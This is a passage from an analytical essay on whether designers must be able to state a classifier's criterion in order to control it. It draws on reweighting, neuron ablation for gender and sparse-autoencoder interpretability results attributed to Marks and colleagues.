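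Designers can sometimes manage with even less. Marks and colleagues list published methods that give some training examples more weight than others, sometimes automatically. Suppose that in the yellow-lamp collection the network misclassifies exactly the 12 photographs in which the lamp and the biopsy disagree, and the designers set the training program to count each of those about 82 times. The six benign moles under yellow light then count for as much as the 494 cancerous ones, and the six cancerous moles under white light count for as much as the 494 benign ones. A network that sorted by lamp would be right on only half of this weighted total, so training pushes it towards a different criterion. The designers need a list of the network's mistakes, but they don't have to notice what the mistakes have in common.

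People can also know what a classifier responds to and still be unable to stop it from responding. In one comparison, Marks and colleagues knew that the unwanted signal was gender and used gender labels to choose 55 neurons to switch off. The classifier's output still matched gender 73.2 per cent of the time. Switching off neurons is a crude way to remove one signal when representations are spread across many neurons.

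Others lack the authority to correct a classifier, even when they know exactly what is wrong with it. An applicant who knows that her car's age counted against her can't change how the lender uses it. A clinic that buys the mole network and discovers that it relies on lamps can't retrain it without the developer's help, though the clinic can control its own lighting.

### What is left of the premise

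According to the third premise of the case against the designers, they control a criterion only if they can state it. If control means the power to correct, the balanced biographies are a counterexample, because they let designers correct a classifier without stating its criterion. Designers can also choose a threshold without stating the criterion. The failed attempt to remove gender by switching off neurons is evidence against the converse, that being able to state a criterion is enough to control it.

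A defender of the premise could point out that all these corrections depended on the right data. Reweighting works only if the collection contains exceptions and the network gets them wrong. The collection of male professors and female nurses had no exceptions to reweight. To balance the data, someone has to suspect that the classifier relies on gender, or at least gather biographies so widely that some female professors are included by chance.

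This supports a narrower premise. Suppose two criteria agree on every example the designers have, and nobody can describe the difference between them. The designers then don't control which one the classifier learns, and will get the one they want only by luck. They may not even know there is a choice. A statement of the criterion is most valuable here, because they can use it to decide which data to collect or, if they can't collect any, which features to remove.

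How long designers stay in this position depends on the task. Biopsies from a second clinic could soon expose the mole network's errors, but to find its own network's errors, a bank would have to lend to some of the applicants the network refused.

Judging the grounds of a decision is different, because people can't judge grounds they don't know. Retraining the loan network on better data might make it more accurate, and even fairer on average, without showing an employee whether it refused an applicant because of her street. When people need to judge the grounds, the premise holds almost unchanged, and the stated criterion must also be faithful to the one the network used. A plausible but false statement would lead the employee to defend a refusal that she ought to reverse.

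Even a faithful statement of the criterion may be incomplete. In the biographies experiment, the autoencoders failed to reproduce 1 to 15 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, depending on the part of the model. Nobody could interpret that remainder, so inspecting the 67 features could not rule out a second shortcut there. The balanced test would have exposed a shortcut that depended on gender, but not one that depended on something the researchers had not thought to balance.
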